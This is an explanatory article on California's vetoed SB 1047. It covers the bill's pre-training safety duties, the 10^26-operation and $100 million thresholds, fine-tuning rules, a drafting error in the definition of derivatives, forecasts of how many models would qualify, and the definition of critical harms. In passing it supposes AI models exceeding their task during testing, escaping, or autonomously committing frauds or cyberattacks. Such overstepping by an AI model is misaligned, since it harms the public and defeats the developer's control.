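# California's SB 1047: the duties that applied before training an AI model, and the reasons for the veto

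## What SB 1047 was and why it acted before training

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a largely unsupervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity. Some of the duties would have applied before a developer began to train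 a model.

### How developers make a large model

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out arbitrary, and the output is noise. During training, computers feed the model passages from an enormous body of text, compare its prediction of each next word fragment with the actual one, and adjust the weights to make its predictions slightly better. This continues for trillions of fragments, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. The model's abilities come from these adjustments rather than from instructions written by engineers, and the developer learns what they are mainly by testing the trained model.

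Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The bill's central figure, 10^26, is a total number of these operations. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also uses a measure of speed, defining a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that rate without interruption would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they take longer.

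Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data, needs far less computation than the initial training. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a June draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, made a rough comparison using tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training samples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By these figures, the initial training used 65 million times as many tokens as it takes to start changing the model's behaviour. The comparison doesn't show how much fine-tuning would make a model harmful, because a change in behaviour is a much smaller thing than a new and dangerous ability.

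A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor how customers use the model, refuse some requests, and withdraw the service. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and fine-tune them. Outside experts can then examine the model, which they cannot do with a closed one, but the company no longer controls the copies.

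### The bill's course through the legislature

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Legislators amended the bill ten times, the last two in the Assembly on 19 and 22 August. The August changes removed both a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false statements of compliance. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16. The Senate then had to vote on the Assembly's changes, and it approved them the next day by 30 to 9. These vote counts come from FastDemocracy's legislative history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Press releases that the Office of Senator Scott Wiener issued that week give slightly different counts. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* puts the Assembly vote at 49 to 15, and *Senator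 Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* puts the final Senate vote at 29 to 9.

The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it alongside its author. Its supporters also included Elon Musk and two Turing Award winners for work on machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Musk and Bengio supported it partly because they believed that AI tools pose significant harms and that the federal government had done too little about them, according to CalMatters (2024), a news outlet that covers state politics. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of trade associations, Meta, OpenAI, and several California Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. The coalition objected mainly that the bill would hold developers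 liable for what other people did with their models (California Chamber of Commerce, *Floor Alert*, 2024).

Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it twenty days later, objecting among other things that it singled out models by their size and cost. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The governor then convened a working group to draft a framework for regulating the largest models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's successor bill.

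### What the enrolled bill required, and when

The enrolled bill is the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. It applied to "covered models", roughly those that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and it set different duties for different stages of a model's development and use. Section numbers below refer to California's Business and Professions Code.

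| When the duty applied | What the bill required | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Before training began | Cybersecurity protections, the capability to carry out a full shutdown, a written safety and security protocol, and reasonable care over other appropriate measures | 22603(a) |
| Before use or release | An assessment of whether the model could cause critical harm, records of the tests, safeguards, and steps to make the model's actions traceable to it; no use or release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | 22603(b)–(c) |
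| Every year from 2026 | An audit by an independent third party | 22603(e) |
| Within 30 days of first use or release, then every year | A statement of compliance to the Attorney General, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior | 22603(f), (h) |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | A report to the Attorney General | 22603(g) |
| When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model | Identity checks and a shutdown capability, both on the part of the computing cluster's operator | 22604 |
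| At all times | Protection for whistleblowers | 22607 |

The duties before use or release went further than a ban on selling dangerous products. They applied before a developer used a covered model for anything other than training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. A company that used a finished model only for its own projects would therefore have had to carry out the assessment first and record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

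The auditor had to check compliance with all of section 22603, including the duties that applied before training. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

SB 1047 defined a reportable incident as any of several events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. These included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The definition applied whether or not the developer had released the model.

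The whistleblower section barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. An employee could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one too small for the rest of the bill to cover, even if the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to run an internal channel for anonymous complaints and send the complainant monthly updates on the investigation.

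The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance. It provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but only if a later state budget paid for it.

### The case for acting before training

The argument for regulating AI developers before they are ready to release a model is that a model can do damage while it is still inside the company. A state could instead wait until that point to step in.

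Theft is the plainest example. The weights are on the developer's machines from the first day of training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* quotes Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, who warned that the theft of a powerful system from a leading laboratory would expose everyone to considerable risk. Weights from the first days of training are worth little to a thief, so the danger grows as training continues. But since nobody can say in advance when a model will become worth stealing, protections are certain to be early enough only if they are in place by the start of training.

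People inside the company can also misuse a model, and the model itself can act harmfully, before any customer sees it. Developers often test a model by letting it write and run programs, sometimes with a connection to other computers, and a model that goes beyond its task may affect systems the developer does not own. The bill's duties before use or release would not have covered these risks, because they excluded training and reasonable evaluation. Any protections for that period had to be in place when it began, because a way to shut down a training run, for example, is not much use if engineers start building it after the run has gone wrong.

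Supporters also point out that nobody can recall published weights. The developer cannot patch or switch off other people's copies, and a small amount of fine-tuning may undo their safeguards. This is a strong reason to test thoroughly before release, but alone it is a weaker reason to act before training, because a law that applied just before publication would address the problem equally well. The case for acting earlier is that a developer that has already spent more than $100 million on computing has a strong motive to conclude that the finished model is safe enough, and would find it harder to weaken a testing plan it had written and published before training.

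The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection based its own case for acting quickly on a passage from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Center argued that AI advances faster than governments make policy, that new systems' abilities are hard to predict and that models spread quickly, so rules that wait for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. This argument concerns when a legislature should act more than when in a model's life a duty should begin.

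When the bill went to the governor, Senator Scott Wiener's office responded to worries about the burden by saying that the bill codified commitments the largest companies had already made voluntarily, including cybersecurity protections and safety evaluations. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, cited its members' signatures on these White House commitments as evidence of progress towards a national approach, which it preferred to a California statute.

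### The case against

Before training, a developer knows how much computing power it intends to use, what data it has collected and how it has designed the model, but not what the model will be able to do. The Chamber of Commerce based its best-known objection on this. An early version of the bill exempted developers who could give reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber wrote that a developer has to train a model to test it, but could not train it until it had made that determination, which left it in a "perpetual catch-22".

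The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was also puzzled that the draft called for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist, and its June 2024 amendments removed the exemption. The enrolled bill required a developer to describe in advance how it would test the model, but not to provide the result. So the literal catch-22 was gone by the time the legislature voted in August.

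It is still hard to write a testing plan for a model with unknown abilities. Whoever writes it may look for the wrong dangers, or make the plan too general to rule anything out. The precautions may also prove unnecessary. The committee acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that a model trained with a tenth as much computing power might one day be capable of causing critical harm. Hinton, in his statement supporting the bill, said that forty years earlier no one would have predicted how far the technology would progress. He took this as a reason for legislation, but a sceptic can take it as a reason to doubt that anyone in 2024 knew what a useful precaution would look like.

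The objection is stronger against some duties than others. Securing the weights and being able to stop a training run require almost no knowledge of what the model will do, and not knowing may even be a stronger reason to do both. Writing a procedure to test whether the model could help make a biological weapon requires much more knowledge, because the developer has to guess what such help would look like. Supporters can reply that the bill let developers revise the protocol and required them to review it every year. Opponents can reply that a plan everyone expects to be rewritten gives little protection at the start, and neither reply refutes the other.

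Because SB 1047 imposed duties before training, it could not rely on tests of the finished model to determine which models it covered. The legislature instead used two facts available at the planning stage, the amount of computation and its cost.

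## Which models were covered: 10^26 operations and $100 million

Under section 22602(e) of the California Legislature's enrolled text, a model was covered only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable assessment of the cost, using "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". A model trained with 10^27 operations for $90 million would not have been covered, nor would one trained with 9×10^25 operations for $200 million.

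The $100 million covered only the cost of computing, not salaries or data. A company that owned its chips still had to calculate that cost at rental prices, even if its own machines were cheaper to run. The calculation used prices at the start of training, so a fall in prices during training did not affect whether a model was covered.

Developers train a modern model in stages, typically first on text and then on tasks that a computer can mark, and section 22602 has no rule on which stages count. The most natural reading is that they all do, since they all train the model, while computing spent on abandoned experiments does not. The section also has no rule for a training run that exceeds its planned size. A developer who planned for 9×10^25 operations and then continued past 10^26 would have come under duties whose deadline, the start of training, had already passed.

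### Where the two figures came from

The 10^26 figure came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the federal government on very large models. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists its thresholds as 10^26 operations for general-purpose systems and 10^23, a thousandth as many, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 adopted only the higher figure, so a biology model covered by the order could have been hundreds of times too small for the bill to cover.

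In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced existing models had used roughly a tenth of the computing needed to reach the bill's threshold. The threshold was therefore a guess about a next generation of models that nobody had yet seen. The committee noted that the European Union had set its threshold at 10^25 operations.

Wiener introduced the bill in February as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", regardless of cost. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models, and any model that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

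The words "in 2024" caused some confusion because they could mean that the bill covered only models trained that year. A footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that the words had survived an earlier round of amendments by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The year then appeared in the performance test. The last version of that test, struck out in the California Legislature's draft of 5 June, would have covered a model trained with enough computing to match, on common benchmarks, what more than 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024.

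This would have made the computing threshold fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If by 2027 they needed only 2×10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, a model trained with 2×10^25 would have come under the bill.

The draft of 5 June replaced the performance test with the $100 million test. Wiener had announced the dollar figure shortly before at a town hall. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, adding that he also did not want to cover people creating smaller models. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a newsletter on state legislation, the change followed complaints from critics who expected many models to pass 10^26 operations in the near future and feared that the performance test would gradually bring in small models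 that were no longer near the frontier.

The performance test was also hard to apply, because a developer would have had to predict a model's benchmark results before training it, and the bill did not specify the benchmarks.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who supported the bill, objected strongly to the change, which replaced an "or" with an "and". Previously, a model was covered if it met either the compute test or the performance test, and the bill's reach grew as technology improved. Now a model had to meet both the compute test and the cost test, and the reach would shrink as computing got cheaper. He thought the old version already dealt with harmless models, because a developer whose model was plainly behind the frontier could claim the limited duty exemption.

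That was a fair defence of the draft as it stood in May, but it no longer held once the Assembly committee removed the exemption later in June. If the performance test had survived, the developer of an unremarkable model in 2028 might have had to meet every duty in the bill, with no simple way to avoid them. Dropping the test still had a drawback, because it would have kept pace with efficiency gains in general-purpose models, although it would have missed a narrow model that was dangerous in one field and mediocre on ordinary benchmarks.

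### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost test matters only if 10^26 operations can cost less than $100 million. Their cost depends on the chip, how well the developer uses it, and the price of renting it.

Take Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024. Its theoretical maximum is 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a large run might achieve 40% of that maximum, a figure that engineers call utilization. The calculation then goes as follows:

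- 989×10^12 operations a second × 0.40 = about 3.96×10^14 operations a second
- 3.96×10^14 × 3,600 seconds = about 1.42×10^18 operations an hour
- 10^26 ÷ 1.42×10^18 = about 70 million chip-hours
- 70 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = about $140 million

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish in 29 days. At about $1.42 per chip-hour, the 70.2 million chip-hours needed for exactly 10^26 operations would cost $100 million. At a lower price, the run would cost less than that, and the bill would not cover the model.

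Rental prices vary widely with the seller and the length of the contract. Outside estimates of AI companies' spending have used figures such as $2.50 an hour for the H100. The table shows how much depends on the price.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4×10^26 |
| $1.42 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $140 million | 7.1×10^25 |
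| $2.50 | $176 million | 5.7×10^25 |
| $3.00 | $211 million | 4.7×10^25 |

At $2 or more, the cost test excludes no models above 10^26 operations, because they all cost more than $100 million to train. At $1, a developer could use up to 1.4×10^26 operations without coming under the bill.

The other assumptions matter as much as the price. The break-even price rises to $1.78 if utilization is 50% instead of 40%, and falls to $1.07 if it is 30%. The precision of the arithmetic has an even larger effect, because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and the bill counted every operation equally. A developer who trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization would need about 35 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $70 million, so the model would not be covered. In practice, developers keep some of the calculations at higher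 precision, so the real saving is smaller.

People who estimated the cost of 10^26 operations in 2024 disagreed about whether it exceeded $100 million. Zvi Mowshowitz cited a rough calculation by Clark that put it at $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chip, and he expected the market cost to drop below $100 million before the end of the year. The assumptions in the table's $2 row give twice Clark's lower figure. The bill did not specify a chip, a utilization rate or a way of averaging prices, so two careful developers planning identical runs slightly above 10^26 operations could reasonably have reached opposite conclusions. This problem disappears for a run several times that size. Under the table's assumptions about the chip, 3×10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at any price above about 47 cents an hour.

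### Inflation and cheaper computing

From 1 January 2026, the $100 million figure would have risen every year with California's consumer price index. If inflation ran at 3% a year, the figure would reach about $109 million in 2028, and the break-even price for 10^26 operations would rise from $1.42 to $1.56 an hour.

A fall in the price of computing would matter much more. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $140 million in 2024 and that the price of an operation then falls by 25% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration. The same run costs $105 million in 2025 and $79 million in 2026. From 2026 on, the cost test determines which models are covered. By 2028 the run costs $44 million, and it takes about 2.5×10^26 operations to reach the indexed threshold of $109 million. Without indexing, it would take 2.3×10^26 to reach $100 million.

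So the bill's reach, measured in operations, would probably have shrunk, and inflation indexing would have shrunk it slightly more. This is why Zvi Mowshowitz called the 10^26 requirement effectively dead. The law firm Foley (2024) likewise told businesses to watch the $100 million figure. But Mowshowitz conceded that the change might make little practical difference, because the largest companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a single model. The cost test mainly helped developers some distance behind those companies.

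### Fine-tuned models and their developers

A fine-tuned model was a covered model in its own right if somebody made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That person became a developer and had to meet the pre-training duties before the fine-tuning began. Someone who did less fine-tuning was not a developer. The company that had trained the original model remained responsible for taking reasonable care over what others might turn it into.

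The fine-tuning rule changed twice during 2024. The draft of 5 June set the threshold at a quarter of the computing used to train the original model. A fine-tuner had to know how much computing the original developer had used to apply this rule, and the draft required developers to supply enough information to work it out. The Assembly committee's amendments replaced the fraction with a fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations. This is easier to apply, but it is a different share of the original computing for each model, ranging from 30% for the smallest possible covered model to 3% for one trained with 10^27 operations.

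The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had doubts about its own figure for fine-tuning. Under that figure, the original developer remained responsible for its model even after someone else had fine-tuned it with almost a third as much computing as the original training. The committee wrote that it was not clear this was possible, and it expected the right figure to emerge as researchers learned how much fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe.

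In August the legislature added the $10 million condition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, presented it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a permanent protection for people who build on open-weight models. He wrote that anyone spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations and that no agency could change this.

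At 2024 prices, however, the threshold of 3×10^25 operations, rather than the $10 million condition, decided who qualified. On the assumptions used above, that many operations take about 21 million chip-hours and cost $42 million at $2 an hour, so a fine-tuner could spend $40 million and still have no duties under the bill. An agency could later lower the number of operations, and the $10 million condition was there to keep a lower threshold from reaching small businesses and researchers.

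Calvin also addressed fine-tuning by more than one party. A person who downloads an open-weight model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. Under the August amendments, only that person's own fine-tuning counted towards the threshold. This could have tempted companies to split a large fine-tuning job among themselves, but Calvin expected the courts to stop anyone who coordinated with others to avoid the law.

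The fine-tuning rule also applied only if the original model was itself a covered model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, took about 3.8×10^25 operations to train, well below the 10^26 threshold. A company that trained it further with another 5×10^25 operations would have had no duties, even though this exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25. If the company had instead added 7×10^25, the model's total would have passed 10^26, but neither Meta nor the company would have performed that many operations alone. The bill defined a developer as the person who performs a covered model's initial training, and it is unclear who would have met that definition in this case.

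### A gap in the definition of a derivative

Many of the bill's duties extended to "covered model derivatives". Section 22602(f) listed four kinds: unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned within certain limits. The definition seems intended to treat a heavily fine-tuned copy as a new covered model and any less modified copy as a derivative of the original.

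The bill describes a fine-tuned derivative as a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". "Exceeds" should almost certainly have been "does not exceed". If someone spends $1 million fine-tuning a covered model at $2 an hour, that pays for about 7×10^23 operations, which is far below the limit. But the cost does not exceed $10 million, so the result is not a fine-tuned derivative. It is also not an unmodified copy or a copy with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, and the job is much too small to create a new covered model.

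| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Literal reading | Probable intention |
|---|---|---|
| 7×10^23 operations, $1 million | Neither a derivative nor a covered model | Derivative |
| 1.4×10^25 operations, $20 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| 3.6×10^25 operations, $50 million | New covered model | New covered model |
| 4×10^25 operations, $9 million, after a steep fall in prices | Neither a derivative nor a covered model | Derivative |

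The drafting history suggests that the legislature made a mistake. In the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in June, a fine-tuned derivative was any copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, so a copy fine-tuned for $1 million qualified. When the legislature added the $10 million condition in August, it put the same phrase in the definitions of a covered model and a derivative. The phrase protected small fine-tuners in the first definition, as Calvin had described, but in the second it excluded almost all fine-tuning done in practice.

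The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the presumably intended definition, "a copy of or modified version of a covered model". A court might have read the definition the same way, since section 7 of the bill called for a liberal construction that served its purposes. But courts hesitate to replace a word with its opposite, and a company facing a penalty would have insisted on the text as written.

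The gap was a problem because cheap fine-tuning is also the obvious way to remove a model's safeguards, but other parts of the bill would have limited the gap's effect. A developer's testing procedure had to address "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards. A critical harm could also be one that the covered model itself had "materially enabled", and the original model plausibly enables whatever its fine-tuned version does. A fine-tuned copy built into an app might also still count as a copy combined with other software. The gap would have mattered most for a developer's own products. For example, a company that spent $1 million adapting its covered model for lawyers could have argued that the adapted version did not need the assessment that the bill required before use or release.

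### Who could change the thresholds

The bill would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating the operation thresholds for newly trained and fine-tuned models as the technology changed. The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds of 10^26 and 3×10^25 operations would have stayed in force until it acted.

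The agency had to set thresholds that reflected technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and that applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. It also had to consider how much computing had gone into models already identified as dangerous, the thresholds used in federal law, and the views of companies, academics and the open-source community. Had the bill become law, the agency would have lost its main federal example almost at once, when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

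The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted the regulator to be able to raise or lower the threshold because it doubted that 10^26 operations would prove to be the right line. It suggested that in five years, rigorously testing models of that size might make no sense if others had used a thousand times as much computing. Raising the threshold would then spare the regulator much pointless work.

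But the agency could not change the dollar figures, so the cost test limited the effect of lowering the computing threshold, though not of raising it. Suppose that in 2027 the agency had found models of 10^25 operations to be dangerous and lowered the threshold to match. At $2 an hour, such a model costs about $14 million to train, so the bill would still not have covered it. The effective threshold would have fallen only to about 7×10^25 operations, the amount of computing that $100 million buys at that price. At any price below $1.42 an hour, lowering the threshold would have had no effect.

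The committee wrote that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly dangerous, the legislature might have to amend the law. It also saw the fixed figure as an advantage, because startups would not have to trust a future regulator to leave them alone. But the fixed figure also meant that the agency could not respond to a dangerous model that was cheap to train, which the Assembly committee had warned about.

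### How many models would have qualified

No model publicly known in 2024 met the definition. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest of 2023, had used an estimated 5×10^25 operations, half the required amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, had used an estimated 3.8×10^25, about the same as Llama 3.1 405B. On the assumptions above, that much computing would have cost about $53 million at $2 an hour, so Llama would also have fallen below the $100 million threshold.

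This changed soon after the veto. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that, by April 2025, estimates put two publicly available models above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, each took several times 10^26 operations to train. Training runs of that size would have met the cost test at any likely price for renting computing power. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, only weeks after the bill could have taken effect, so xAI must have begun training it before the pre-training duties could have applied.

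No comparable public estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers do not disclose how much computing they used. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus at around 10^26 operations, but this is a round number for a thought experiment about 1940s computers, so it cannot show whether any particular model was above the threshold. Under SB 1047, outsiders would have had the same difficulty until a company published its safety and security protocol, because the company itself would have decided whether its model qualified.

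Kumar and Manning, researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the most detailed public forecast of how many models will pass the compute threshold. Their median estimate is 81 models by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. The counts in the table are cumulative.

| By the end of | Above 10^26 operations: median (90% interval) | Above 10^27 operations: median (90% interval) |
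|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The paper started with the world's total computing for AI and divided it among models. Epoch's database of notable models implied that this total was growing 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast of chip production and data centres implied 3.4-fold. The paper used a weighted average of 4.1-fold, giving the lower rate three times the weight of the higher one. It assumed that 40% of the computing would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that, with the rest going to running models for customers and to research.

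To divide the training share among individual models, they used a pattern in the data from 2017 to 2023. Models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest used about 90% of all training computing, models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size used about 9%, and so on. They also had to assume what share of the total the largest model would take, and used values from about 5% to 50%. They ran the simulation a thousand times with different values, each time generating random models until the computing at each scale was used up.

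To check their method, the researchers applied it to 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. This is limited support, because they had used data from those years to build the method. The result for 2024 is a somewhat better test. The method estimated 23 models above 10^25 operations, and Epoch had counted 24, although the researchers had supplied the true size of that year's largest model.

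The forecast's count differs from the number of models SB 1047 would have covered. It overcounts in some ways, because it includes models from anywhere in the world, some of which California could not have regulated, and applies no cost test. If computing became cheap enough to raise the effective threshold to 2.5×10^26 operations, as in the illustration above, the median count for 2028 would be between 27 and 81. The forecast also undercounts in some ways, because Epoch's database leaves out models that are not notable and the forecast ignores heavily fine-tuned models, which the bill could have treated as new ones. One company may release several large models, so the number of developers would be smaller than the number of models.

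Even so, the forecast seems to conflict with how supporters described the bill. According to Transformer, Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said at Wiener's town hall that the definition would reach "an extraordinarily small number of companies". That was true in 2024, when no known model exceeded the threshold. If the forecast is roughly right, Kagan's description would have become less true every year. Whether the definition stayed narrow would have depended on how quickly the price of computing fell and how often the agency raised the threshold.

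## The safety and security protocol and the standard of reasonable care

The bill required a developer whose planned model met both the computing test and the cost test to adopt a safety and security protocol before training began, a written plan for avoiding unreasonable risks of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm at length but left courts to decide which risks were unreasonable.

### What counted as a critical harm

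Section 22602(g) of the California Legislature's enrolled text lists four kinds of critical harm. The dollar figures would have risen with inflation from 2026.

| Kind of harm | Minimum scale | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | Someone creates or uses the weapon |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | The model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it |
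| Conduct by the model itself | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | The model acts with little human oversight, and a person who did the same would commit a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Other grave harm to public safety and security | Severity comparable to the harms above | None |

The bill set no minimum number for mass casualties, so a court would have had to decide whether, say, twenty deaths were enough. In the weapons category, no amount of financial damage could substitute for mass casualties. A terrorist attack that contaminated a city centre with radioactive material and caused $5 billion of damage, but killed or injured no one, would have counted only if a court found it comparable in severity to the other harms.

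A covered model, or a derivative of one, also had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, his close reading of the August text, takes "materially" to mean that the model made a significant contribution and that the contribution affected the outcome. The bill then excluded three groups of harms:

- harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model;
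- harms from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially add to that software's ability to do harm;
- harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing a model.

The last exclusion concerns the developer's conduct. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have asked whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions (the "but-for" test). Because the exclusion mentions "storing," a developer that kept its weights on a badly protected server could have been responsible for what a thief did with them.

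Under the bill, a harm would not count as a critical harm if it came from information that an ordinary person could have found without the model. For example, a covered model might repeat a passage on growing a dangerous bacterium from a textbook that any large library holds. If a user followed the passage and killed hundreds of people, the exclusion would apply. The summary gives the example of bioweapon "cookbooks" that are easy to find with a search engine.

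Now suppose the model combines findings from forty specialist papers, turns them into steps a beginner can follow, and explains why their first attempt failed. Every paper is public, but an ordinary person could not reasonably have worked out those instructions from them, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The exclusion also never applies to harm a model causes through its own actions. A model that shut down a power grid by itself could cause a critical harm even if it used only well-known hacking techniques.

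The legislature had trouble wording this exclusion. The draft of 5 June counted a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced this test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information, but admitted that the new wording was also imperfect. One problem was that dangerous text on the internet might have come from another advanced AI system. The final version excludes only information available from "sources other than a covered model", which solves the problem only if a court treats the AI system, rather than the website, as the source.

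In a second case, a gang uses AI to clone executives' voices, telephones their companies' accountants and steals $10 million. This fraud is not a critical harm, because the gang uses no weapon and attacks no critical infrastructure, people direct the crime, and the loss is a fiftieth of $500 million, too small to be comparable with the other harms. Ordinary criminal and civil law still applies.

The answer might change if a covered model ran such frauds by itself. The committee's June text counted only serious or violent felonies, which exclude most fraud. The final text counted any crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including theft by deception. A model that stole $10 million from each of fifty companies, with little human supervision, would take $500 million. The bill has no rule on whether to add separate thefts together, although its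 critical infrastructure provision covers a "series of cyberattacks".

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to this choice of harms in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought the bill was skewed towards hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that California's legislature usually considers one proposal at a time, and he listed nine other AI bills then before it, several of them on deepfakes.

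That answers the charge of neglect well, but it doesn't settle whether the larger dangers were real enough to need a law. Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Wiener cited press reports that national security experts had found models rapidly approaching a dangerous level of ability with biological weapons. Both could be right, since models can be growing more dangerous before there is much evidence of harm.

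### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

The bill required a developer to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, but not to eliminate the risk. Courts already use this standard in negligence cases, and it replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard of earlier drafts.

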